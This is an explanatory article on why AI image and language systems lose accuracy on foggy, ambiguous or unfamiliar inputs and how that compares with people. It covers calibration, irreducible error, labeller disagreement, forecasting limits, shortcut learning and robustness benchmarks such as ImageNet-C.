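# How noisy, ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs degrade AI systems, and how people compare

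## Kinds of poor input and how their damage is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that label images, transcribe speech, answer questions or steer cars do best on inputs that resemble their training data. Their accuracy drops when a picture is foggy or blurred, when a question contains typing errors or could mean two things, and when a situation is unlike anything in that data. Engineers call the ability to keep performing well in such conditions robustness. People also lose accuracy in fog and in noisy rooms, so human performance is the natural comparison, though human judgement also has measurable faults.

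### One task, four photographs

An AI system that names the animal in a photograph can fail for reasons that have little in common. It will probably recognize a zebra in clear daylight if its training data held thousands of similar photographs. It may well give a wrong answer if the zebra is in fog, if the shape could equally be a duck or a rabbit, or if the animal's species appeared nowhere in the training data.

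Fog is a case of noise, meaning random or irrelevant variation in an input that carries no information about the right answer. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, fogged photographs by measured amounts, using a standard physical model. In that model each point of the picture mixes light from the scene with whitish light that the fog scatters into the camera. The scene's share of the mixture is

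t = e^(−3.912 z / V)

where z is the distance to the object and V is the visibility range, the distance at which the contrast of a black target falls to 2 per cent. For a zebra 14 metres away the share is about 42 per cent when visibility is 62.5 metres, and about 3 per cent when visibility is 15.6 metres. The rest is veil.

What counts as noise depends on the task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added artificial cloud to satellite images to see how well models could still classify the land below. They did not add cloud in a second group of tests, because the task for one of the datasets was to map the clouds, and extra cloud would have changed the right answers.

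An ambiguous input, such as the duck-rabbit drawing, supports two or more reasonable readings, so no single answer is right without further information, even if the image is perfectly sharp. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, asked language models that accept images to list every animal in pictures of this kind. The models, like most people, usually named one. Even near the angle at which the two readings balanced, one model put only about 10 per cent of its probability on answers that named more than one animal. It could list two animals in general, since it put at least 98 per cent on such answers when shown a duck and a rabbit side by side. A picture can also be both noisy and ambiguous, as when it has so few pixels that some people see a cat in it and others a dog.

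The unknown species is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind that was absent from the system's training data or very rare in it. Distribution shift is the wider term for any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. SpeciesNet, one of the largest wildlife classifiers, was trained on more than 60 million images and covers about 2,000 species. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* that such a model will label an animal from outside its list as one of the listed species, often with high confidence. They distinguish this from a familiar species in a night-time infrared image when all the training photographs were taken in daylight. Both inputs are unfamiliar, but the species in the infrared image is on the list, so rejecting the image would be a mistake.

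Whether a noisy input is also unfamiliar depends on what the model trained on. For years researchers used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, static, weather effects and digital damage, to test models on conditions absent from their training. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) showed that the image collections now gathered from the web contain pictures with the same defects. A blurred photograph that is out of distribution for a model trained only on sharp ones is therefore ordinary for a model trained on images from the web.

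Ambiguity and unfamiliarity are worth separating because they can call for different responses. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a system that classifies facial expressions should defer judgement on a face that human labellers disagree about, but reject an input that does not belong to the task. A single uncertainty score puts both kinds of input on the same side of any threshold, whereas using a separate score for each kind of uncertainty distinguished them.

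### When the inputs change and when the answers change

Statisticians classify distribution shifts using a notation in which X is the input and Y is the right answer. P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Photographs of zebras may get darker or foggier, but "zebra" is still the right answer. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives changed lighting as a typical case. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. For example, zoologists long treated giraffes as one species with nine subspecies, but a specialist group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature now recognises four species, following its review, *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe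 (Giraffa spp.)*. A system that learned the old scheme can work as trained on a flawless photograph and still give an outdated species name. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists other kinds of shift, including label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes, as it would if someone moved the camera to a place with fewer zebras.

Some cases do not fit this scheme neatly. Lehmann and colleagues treat cloud, sensor noise and blur as covariate shift only to the extent that the right label remains recoverable. At their highest setting, cloud covers the entire image. The image may still be labelled "forest", but nothing visible suggests a forest rather than a harbour, so it is hard to argue that P(Y|X) is unchanged.

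Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, proved that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when new inputs lie wholly outside the range of the training data. Concept shift means that the right answer for an input has changed, but the training data don't establish an earlier answer for inputs that never occurred in them, so the measured shift can take any value. Chen and Xia instead pair each new input with training inputs close to it and compare the answers across the pairs. Whether the concept has shifted for the unknown species may therefore have no definite answer until someone decides which known animals to compare it with.

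### From input to answer

A trained classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers and uses them to compute a score for each answer on a fixed list. It then rescales the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The system gives the answer with the largest share and uses the size of that share as its confidence. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the classifier gets labelled examples right. The classifier can't answer "none of these" unless its developers build that option in, so it identifies an unknown species as a known one.

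A language model has no such fixed list. It first cuts text into tokens, the words or pieces of words it handles as single units. A vision-language model, which also accepts images, converts the picture into tokens too, typically one for each small patch. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes this design. An operation called attention then updates the numbers that represent each token with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. This allows "bank" to mean one thing near "river" and another near "loan", but a token irrelevant to the answer can also receive some of the weight.

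A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In the duck-rabbit experiment, Takatsuki and colleagues started the model's answer with "I see a" and recorded what it was likely to write next. When the drawing was upright, tokens for a bird or duck were most likely. After a slight rotation, the most likely token was "rabb", the first piece of "rabbit". A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps become part of the text it works from, so a later step can correct an early misreading or build on it.

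### Accuracy and the size of a drop

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If it falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the absolute drop is 20 percentage points and the relative drop is 25 per cent, because 20 is a quarter of 80. Headlines often report a drop without specifying which kind it is.

The choice of measure can change which system looks more fragile. If blur lowers system A's accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent and system B's from 50 to 40, both lose 10 points. B looks worse if the drop is measured as a share of original accuracy, because it loses 20 per cent and A loses 11. A looks worse if errors are counted, because its errors double while B's rise by a fifth. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two models by dividing one's drop in points by the other's, a ratio that would rate A and B as equally sensitive. All of these figures are correct, but readers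 need both systems' original accuracies to interpret them.

On a question with four options, a system that extracts nothing from the picture still scores about 25 per cent by guessing. A fall from 95 to 60 per cent is therefore halfway to the level of guessing. Fauzan and Surya use this halfway point as their marker of collapse. In fog, the five small vision-language models they tested reached it at visibilities between 12.1 and 15.9 metres. These distances are approximate because they rely on software estimates of how far away each object was.

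Many test sets, following ImageNet-C, grade damage from 1 to 5, but the grades have no common unit, so a system described as "robust up to severity 5" may have faced only mild damage. Fauzan and Surya calculated that ImageNet-C's five grades of fog correspond to visibilities of only 55 to 110 metres, and their models stayed within 5 points of normal accuracy at all five. In the satellite tests, grade 5 cloud cut average accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent.

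### Confidence and calibration

Researchers measure calibration as well as accuracy, because accuracy shows only how often a system is wrong, not whether anyone could have noticed. Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent of them are correct.

Suppose the animal-naming system reports 93 per cent confidence in every answer, and fog lowers its accuracy from 95 to 70 per cent.

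| | Clear photographs | Foggy photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| Stated confidence | 93% | 93% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −2 points | +23 points |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 that the confidence implies | 70 | 70 |
| Actual wrong answers per 1,000 | 50 | 300 |

In clear weather the system is slightly underconfident. In fog it makes six times as many mistakes as in clear weather, and more than four times as many as its confidence implies. A ranger who checked only the answers with confidence below 90 per cent would check none.

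To compute expected calibration error, the usual summary figure, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Here every answer falls into one bin, so the error is that bin's gap, 2 points in clear weather and 23 in fog.

Real systems have done worse than this invented one. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, about a hundred food photographs with four possible labels each. Severe darkening cut its accuracy from 99 to 22 per cent, about the level of guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87 per cent. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, four of Fauzan and Surya's five models also did no better than guessing, while their average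 stated confidence ranged from 61 to 100 per cent. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

A user can ask a language model to write its confidence as a number, or an engineer can read the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. The two measures can disagree, and low calibration error does not show that either is useful. On Ferdous's undamaged photographs, the model wrote roughly 90 per cent almost every time and was nearly always right, so the written number looked well calibrated, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

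A system can become less accurate and still be well calibrated. Dong and colleagues proved that calibration survives a covariate shift if, among inputs that receive the same confidence, the average chance of each answer being right stays the same. A system could lose 25 points of accuracy in fog and remain calibrated if its confidence fell with its accuracy.

Ambiguous inputs make the measure itself unreliable, because it assumes each input has one right answer. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial dataset in which one group of inputs had a 70–30 split between two labels. A standard correction fitted to the majority label cut calibration error from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent when scored against that label, but raised it from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent when scored against the real split. The correction had pushed confidence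 towards certainty on inputs where the correct figure was 70 per cent. Tao and colleagues argue that such disagreement is part of the task rather than a labelling mistake to fix.

### Four explanations of the loss

All of this concerns unintentional damage to inputs. Gupta and Passerone distinguish it from adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to make a system fail. An attacker searches for the most harmful change, however unlikely it would be in nature, whereas errors caused by weather, cheap microphones and hurried typing are not selected for the harm they do. A system's robustness to one kind of input is weak evidence of its robustness to the other.

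Researchers explain unintended losses of accuracy in four ways. The input may not contain enough information to determine the answer, which leaves an irreducible error that no observer could avoid. The system may rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but fail when conditions change. The training data may not have covered the case, so that a wider range of examples would restore much of the lost accuracy. Or the task may be hard for people too, which researchers test by comparing the accuracy of people and machines and measuring error consistency, the extent to which both fail on the same items.

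## The view that the answer is no longer in the input

If fog completely hides a zebra's stripes in a photograph, neither software nor a field biologist can recover them from the image. On this view, any observer would lose part of the accuracy that AI systems lose on poor inputs, and better training would not restore that part.

The strongest argument for this view doesn't depend on how the observer works. Suppose cloud is so thick that a forest and a harbour produce the same white satellite image. An observer that answers "forest" for that image will also answer "forest" when the harbour is underneath, and guessing at random does no better on average. A more intelligent observer can't do better either, because nothing in the image distinguishes the two.

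Partial damage has the same effect to a lesser degree. In thick fog, a zebra might supply only 3 per cent of the light in its part of the picture. An ordinary digital photograph stores brightness in 256 steps, so everything between the blackest and the whitest stripe has to fit into about eight of them, and random sensor noise can cover several. With a perfect recording, software could recover the stripes by subtracting the fog's light and multiplying the remainder by 33, but in an ordinary photograph this multiplies the noise too.

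The data processing inequality is a general theorem of information theory. If a computation has access to a source only through some input, its output cannot carry more information about the source than the input did. This limit applies to sharpening, noise removal, larger networks and longer chains of reasoning, which are all computations on the input. A program that "restores" crisp stripes to an animal photographed in fog takes them from its training photographs, so it would probably draw the usual coat even if this animal had an unusual one.

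The theorem limits only how much information the picture can provide. Sharpening the picture can still help a person or a network that wasn't using all of that information. Background knowledge can help too, because it doesn't come from the picture. For example, knowing that horses are rare in the reserve makes "zebra" a better guess.

### The best possible observer

To put a number on the limit, statisticians imagine an ideal observer, a calculated decision-maker that uses all the information in the input. It works out how probable each answer is and gives the most probable one. Its chance of being wrong on that input is one minus the highest probability, and the average of this over all inputs is the irreducible error, also called the Bayes error. For questions with two possible answers, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*,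 use the form

irreducible error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the probability, given the input, that a particular one of the two answers is right.

Suppose 1,000 foggy photographs each show a zebra or a horse. In 700 of them, the visible detail makes one animal 98 per cent probable, and in the other 300 the more likely animal is only 60 per cent probable. The ideal observer makes about 14 mistakes on the clearer pictures and 120 on the murkier ones, for an error rate of 13.4 per cent. If a classifier has an error rate of 20 per cent on the same photographs, the fog therefore does not explain 6.6 percentage points of its error. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) argues that the ideal observer's error rate is worth knowing because it separates a model's faults from the difficulty of its task.

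### Two signals in noise

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, gives the ideal observer's accuracy when the statistics of the noise are known. Suppose an instrument measures how stripy an animal looks. Its readings average 0 for horses and 2 for zebras, and noise scatters them around those averages in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the distance between the averages by the standard deviation gives d′ ("d-prime"), which is 2 here.

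If the two animals are equally common, the best rule is to answer "zebra" for any reading above the midpoint, 1. A mistake then requires noise of more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction. In general

accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Φ(1) is 84 per cent, and no other rule can beat that with a single reading. Doubling the noise halves d′ and lowers the limit to 69 per cent. Averaging several independent readings shrinks the noise by the square root of their number, so four looks restore the 84 per cent.

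| Noise (standard deviation) | Looks averaged | d′ | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 4, independent | 2 | 84% |
| 2 | 16, independent | 4 | 98% |
| 2 | 4, with half the noise variance common to all | 1.26 | 74% |

The bottom row is realistic for a camera that takes several frames through the same bank of fog. Noise that is identical in every frame doesn't average out, so in that example even an unlimited number of frames would raise accuracy only to 76 per cent.

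The formula can also be used in reverse, to convert a score into an effective noise level. A person or network that scores 69 per cent where the ideal observer scores 84 performs as though the noise were twice as strong as it is, and the 15-point gap is due to the person or network rather than the input. This comparison is clearest when an experimenter has made the signals and added the noise. Nobody knows the true probability that a particular blurry snapshot shows a dog, so for natural inputs researchers have to estimate the lowest achievable error rate, for example by asking many people to judge the same inputs.

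### When labellers disagree

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour pictures, each only 32 pixels square, in ten categories. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 judgements for each image. People had little trouble with most of the pictures, but *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes one, whose official label is deer, on which the labellers did not agree at all.

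The same pattern appears in text, where nothing is blurred. In natural language inference, a labeller reads a context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, most of them of this type. One context describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people called the statement definitely correct and fifty called it neither. The labellers had passed a screening test and were given hidden check questions throughout, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the split.

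In another item, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original labellers called this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". Here the extra labels corrected a small panel's mistake, whereas for the parachute item they only confirmed that the sentence supports two readings. Such cases are more common in ChaosNLI than in ordinary data because, for two of its three sources, Nie and colleagues picked items on which the original five labellers had split three to two.

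A single "correct" label is misleading in both situations. The official answer for the parachute is "definitely correct", so a system that matches people perfectly, by putting half its probability on each reading, is still marked right or wrong according to which reading it happens to output. Bad labels can also make a weak system look as if it has reached the limit. On the items from MNLI, one of the source datasets, the language model RoBERTa-large agreed with the old labels 67 per cent of the time. The majority vote of a fresh panel of 100 people, on a sample of 200 items, agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. Against the new majority labels, the model scored 64 per cent and the panel 86 per cent, a gap that the old labels had hidden.

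Because of this, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses ChaosNLI to compare the spread of a model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. The spread of human answers is also useful in training. When Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of image network on it instead of on single labels, average accuracy on a set of less familiar images rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent, and the networks were much less confident when they were wrong.

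Disagreement can also be used to estimate irreducible error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. If 40 of 50 people say a picture shows an animal and 10 say a vehicle, the minimum error rate for that picture is estimated at 0.2, and the average over all pictures is the estimated floor. When Ishida and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10H, a Vision Transformer had an error rate below the floor. They suspected at first that it had overfitted to the test images, but it stayed below the floor on a newly collected set.

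Their explanation is that the official labels came from image searches made before the pictures were shrunk, whereas the 51 human judgements came from CIFAR-10H labellers who saw only the shrunken versions. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) puts the network's error at 0.05 per cent, or five images in 10,000, when the task is only to tell animals from vehicles. The network worked from the small pictures too, so they must have held information that untrained people clicking through 200 of them didn't extract. Human disagreement can therefore make the estimated error floor too high. Having too few labels per image lowers the estimate, because a few people can agree by chance, but Ushio and colleagues proved that with about 50 labels per image this error is at most 0.28 points here.

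Ishida and colleagues also applied the method to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and estimated an irreducible error of 6.8 to 9.6 per cent for its decisions to accept or reject papers from 2017 to 2023. They assumed that each decision was a random draw, with odds set by the reviewers' scores. The estimate is better read as a limit on predicting the committee's decisions from those scores than as a limit on recognizing good papers, since nobody has an independent record of which papers were good.

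### Uncertainty that another look would remove

Researchers who want an AI system to report its own uncertainty commonly divide that uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the system has learned, because the input doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer, as when thick fog obscures the object in a photograph. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the system has learned, so more training can reduce it. A classifier has this second kind when it is given a sharp photograph of a species that was not in its training data.

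Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the system may do next. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that aleatoric uncertainty usually falls when someone measures more features of each case. In fog, adding a thermal camera, or radar and lidar on a car, may settle a case that could not be settled from the photograph alone. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, make the same objection about conversation, where a vague question is irreducibly uncertain for a system that must answer at once but not for one that can ask the user what they meant. Conversely, a gap in knowledge that looked fixable can turn out to be permanent when every further search finds nothing.

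*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the other half of the definition. It constructs a case in which a yes-or-no fact remains a coin toss however much data arrives from the usual source, although a single observation from elsewhere would settle it. For example, if a wildlife camera is on the north bank of a river and the question is which of two species lives on the south bank, one picture from the south bank would help more than a million more from the north. The paper treats this as a third category, uncertainty that only data from a different source can remove.

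Specialists still don't agree on what the terms mean. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if defined as the number of hypotheses remaining. They also cite experiments in which the two scores, computed by a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the scores measured nearly the same thing. Separate scores did help distinguish ambiguous faces from inputs foreign to the task, but they may not help in other systems.

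These objections don't refute the theorem, but they narrow the claims it can support. A floor on error applies only to a particular input and question. No observer could do better from this photograph alone, but someone who walked closer to the scene might.

### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

A forecast starts from measurements of the present, which may not contain the answer. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argue that this limits how well any intelligence can predict, even a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Every instrument has finite precision, and quantum effects leave a margin of error that no instrument can remove. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so this error eventually becomes as large as the quantity the forecaster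 wants to predict.

The arithmetic is discouraging. If errors double every T days, a forecast stays useful for

T × log₂(E / e) days

where e is the error in the starting measurements and E is the largest error the user can tolerate. Halving e buys T more days. If errors double daily, making every measurement on Earth a thousand times more precise buys ten.

Heninger and Johnson concede that performance on many tasks could still go well above the human level. Averages can also remain predictable when chaos makes individual events unpredictable. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable in principle, but they consider the details unsettled.

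Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, extends the case to national security in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, arguing that AI won't end intelligence surprises. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded from past Soviet behaviour that there were no offensive missiles on the island. A system trained on history would be inclined to make the same mistake. Brenner adds that the same present can lead to several outcomes, and that governments, unlike the weather, react to what others do.

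Brenner's examples support different conclusions. More observation could fill the gap in information about Cuba, and a U-2 flight in October 1962 did. In 1973, by Brenner's account, Israel's military intelligence chief had ample evidence that Egypt intended to cross the Suez Canal but refused to believe it, so the answer was in the input and the observer failed. Only contingency and feedback would limit every forecaster, and Brenner doesn't estimate how close today's forecasts are to those limits. He also calls the future "not amenable to probabilistic quantification", which seems too strong, because weather forecasters routinely assign probabilities to uncertain weather, and anyone can check how well calibrated they are.

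### A forecast corrected in hindsight

The most direct test of the ceiling has also come from weather forecasting. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested how good forecasts would be with better starting data. They used GraphCast, a model trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere and compared it with the weather that followed. They then traced the error back through the network to find small changes to the starting data that would have reduced it, and repeated this many times over gradually longer forecasts.

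Forecast error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a subset of 61 cases tuned over 32 days, the forecasts kept detectable skill for 33 days and practically useful skill for 27.5, compared with a conventional limit of about two weeks. On average, the changes were no larger than the errors such reconstructions typically contain.

The experiment shows that good starting states exist for GraphCast, but leaves open whether the day's observations could have identified them. Many starting states fit one day's observations about equally well, and the optimization chose among them using the weather it was meant to predict. No forecaster, not even an ideal observer, can do that in advance, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such states in real time. The result therefore doesn't establish that most forecast error comes from the starting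 data, or that the true ceiling is about twice as high as meteorologists had thought, though it may seem to imply both.

The corrections also seem to have partly compensated for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same corrected data to Pangu-Weather, a model with a quite different design, its four-day forecast error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

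Vonich and Hakim followed this up in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), using 36 starting dates. This time they also tried leaving the starting data unchanged and fitting a small adjustment to the model for each forecast, which cut error over ten days by 76 per cent. Correcting only the starting data cut it by 79 per cent, and correcting both cut it by 80 per cent. Because either correction alone removed almost as much error as both together, the size of the improvement did not show whether the error came from the starting data or the model.

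To separate the two, they accepted a change to the starting data only if it improved the forecasts of both models. Corrections made under that rule reduced error by 31 per cent in GraphCast and 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather. These reductions are probably the better guide to how much the starting data matter, although the models may share faults that the test does not detect. Vonich and Hakim earlier read the 30-day result as evidence of a longer natural limit, but they now doubt this because the tuning may have overfitted to individual stretches of weather.

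The argument from chaos still holds, because GraphCast is itself chaotic, and small differences between its starting states double about once a day. But the experiments cast doubt on where the limit of prediction lies. If that limit is uncertain for the atmosphere, confident claims about where it lies for politics deserve little weight.

### How close real systems come to the limit

A limit on accuracy explains a system's errors only if the system is near that limit, as some are. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, Ishida and colleagues measured an error of 3.9 per cent for an ordinary network, against an estimated minimum of 3.5 per cent.

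In other cases, models could do much better with the same input. On the MNLI items, the panel of people beat the model by 22 points using the same sentences. Fauzan and Surya's five small models did not all collapse at the same fog density, and the most robust still got useful information from images on which the weakest had already failed. The fog was the same for both, so it can't fully explain the weaker model's losses. Retraining a network on distorted images works as a test for the same reason, since any accuracy it regains on new distorted images must depend on information that was already in them.

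A fall in one system's accuracy is weak evidence that the answer is missing from the input, because a better observer might still find it. If any observer succeeds, that proves the information was there. Showing that the answer is gone requires either a calculation of how well an ideal observer would do or a demonstration that different scenes produce the same input, as they do under complete cloud. Researchers seldom have either for everyday photographs and questions.

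## The view that machines rely on cues that noise destroys

When a classifier fails to recognize a zebra in light fog, but a field biologist could identify it from the same photograph, the fault lies with the classifier. On this view, the classifier learned an easy way to label its training pictures correctly, and the fog removed the cues it relied on.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many such shortcuts. One network recognized cows on grass but not on a beach. Another system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. Animals also use shortcuts. Rats in one maze experiment seemed to have remarkable colour vision, but researchers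 found that the rats were telling the colours apart by the smell of the paint.

### How training selects a cue

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the process by training a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use their position rather than their shape.

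A model could sort the training pictures correctly by at least three cues: the shape's outline, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Developers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they set aside, which contains the same coincidences as the training pictures, so they can't tell from the results which cue it uses. They can detect a shortcut only by testing the model on pictures made under different conditions.

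The rule a network learns depends on what is easy for it to learn, which depends on its design, its data, its training objective and the procedure that adjusts its weights. A convolutional network could not have used position in this way, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture. The most common training objective also tends to stop driving further learning once a simple cue predicts the labels. More data may not help, because cows usually stand on grass and most new photographs would show them there. Whether training sets gathered from the whole web escape this problem depends on how well they cover unusual cases, such as cows away from grass.

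### A zebra, a horse and two cues

Suppose a network learns to tell zebras from horses using equal numbers of photographs of each. Coat texture indicates the right animal in 98 per cent of the training photographs, and body shape does so in 90 per cent. A network that relies on texture makes 20 mistakes per 1,000 photographs, while one that relies on shape makes 100, so training favours texture.

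Using both cues would not raise the score. If the cues err independently, texture is right and shape wrong in 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8 per cent of pictures, while shape is right and texture wrong in 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8 per cent. Texture is therefore more likely to be right whenever the two disagree, so the best rule for combining them gives the same answers as texture alone.

Fine static would hide the stripes but leave the outline visible. No animal would then look striped, so the texture network would answer "horse" every time and be right half the time.

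| Rule | Clear pictures | Stripes hidden by static |
|---|---|---|
| Texture only | 98% | 50% |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% |
| Texture, switching to shape when the coat is unreadable | 98% | 90% |

The ideal observer would follow the rule in the bottom row and still get 10 per cent of the noisy pictures wrong. The texture network gets 50 per cent wrong, and the extra 40 points come from the cue it relies on.

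The example is more extreme than most real cases. Training usually rewards appropriate confidence as well as right answers, and shape helps with confidence, because the ideal level is 99.8 per cent when the cues agree and 84 per cent when they disagree. A real network will therefore probably learn something about shape but give it too little weight for noisy pictures. Thick fog or heavy blur would also damage the outline, so the shape user would lose accuracy too.

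### Networks and people on distorted pictures

The experiments behind this view began before it had a name. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, a 2018 conference paper by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, compared three convolutional networks with people on pictures distorted in twelve ways, including blur, rotation, low contrast and static. The networks had all been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The people made 82,880 judgements in a laboratory. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing by the brain, and the person then picked one of 16 categories.

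People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on everything else, by a little on low-contrast pictures and by a lot on blur and static. Their mistakes also differed. Under heavy static, one network labelled almost everything a bottle, while people's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

The researchers then trained new networks on the distorted pictures. Each one beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, but the skill was very narrow. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance (6.25 per cent) on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to people. Training on eight kinds of distortion at once produced high accuracy on all eight, but only 11 to 14 per cent on a kind of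 noise left out of the mixture, compared with over 70 per cent for a network trained on that noise.

### Elephant skin on a cat

To find out whether networks were using texture or shape, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made them with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They told participants that there was no right answer and asked them to click on whatever they saw.

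Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1 per cent of the time, and three other networks chose it between 17 and 43 per cent of the time.

In the same study, the researchers tried to change the preference by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained only on these pictures chose shape 81 per cent of the time. It also coped better with every distortion tested except blur, although it had trained on none of them. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60 per cent instead of 76, but training on both sets together recovered nearly all of the loss. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that rain, snow and static easily disturb local texture but leave shape fairly stable, and that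 relying on shape could explain why people are so robust.

### Scoring the damage

Researchers needed a common test to compare such results between laboratories. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of image damage at five levels of severity. They asked researchers not to train on those 15 types.

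Some types of damage are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each score by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. For one type of damage,

corruption error = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the tested network's error rates at the five grades and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 types. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

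A low mCE can simply reflect high accuracy on clean pictures. Suppose AlexNet's error rates at the five grades are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent, and a newer network's are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The newer network's corruption error is 300/400, or 75. But if their error rates on clean pictures are 44 and 24 per cent, damage has added a total of 180 points to each network's error rates, and the newer one is no more robust. The relative mCE subtracts the clean error rate from every term, which here would give 100.

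The real figures were similar. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105, so its accuracy fell slightly more than AlexNet's when pictures were damaged, although it made little more than half as many errors on clean ones. Adding the repainted photographs to its training lowered its mCE to 69.3. Size also helped. A much larger relative of ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1 without any attempt to change which cues it used, so a better score needn't come from removing a shortcut.

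### Does protection carry over to new noise?

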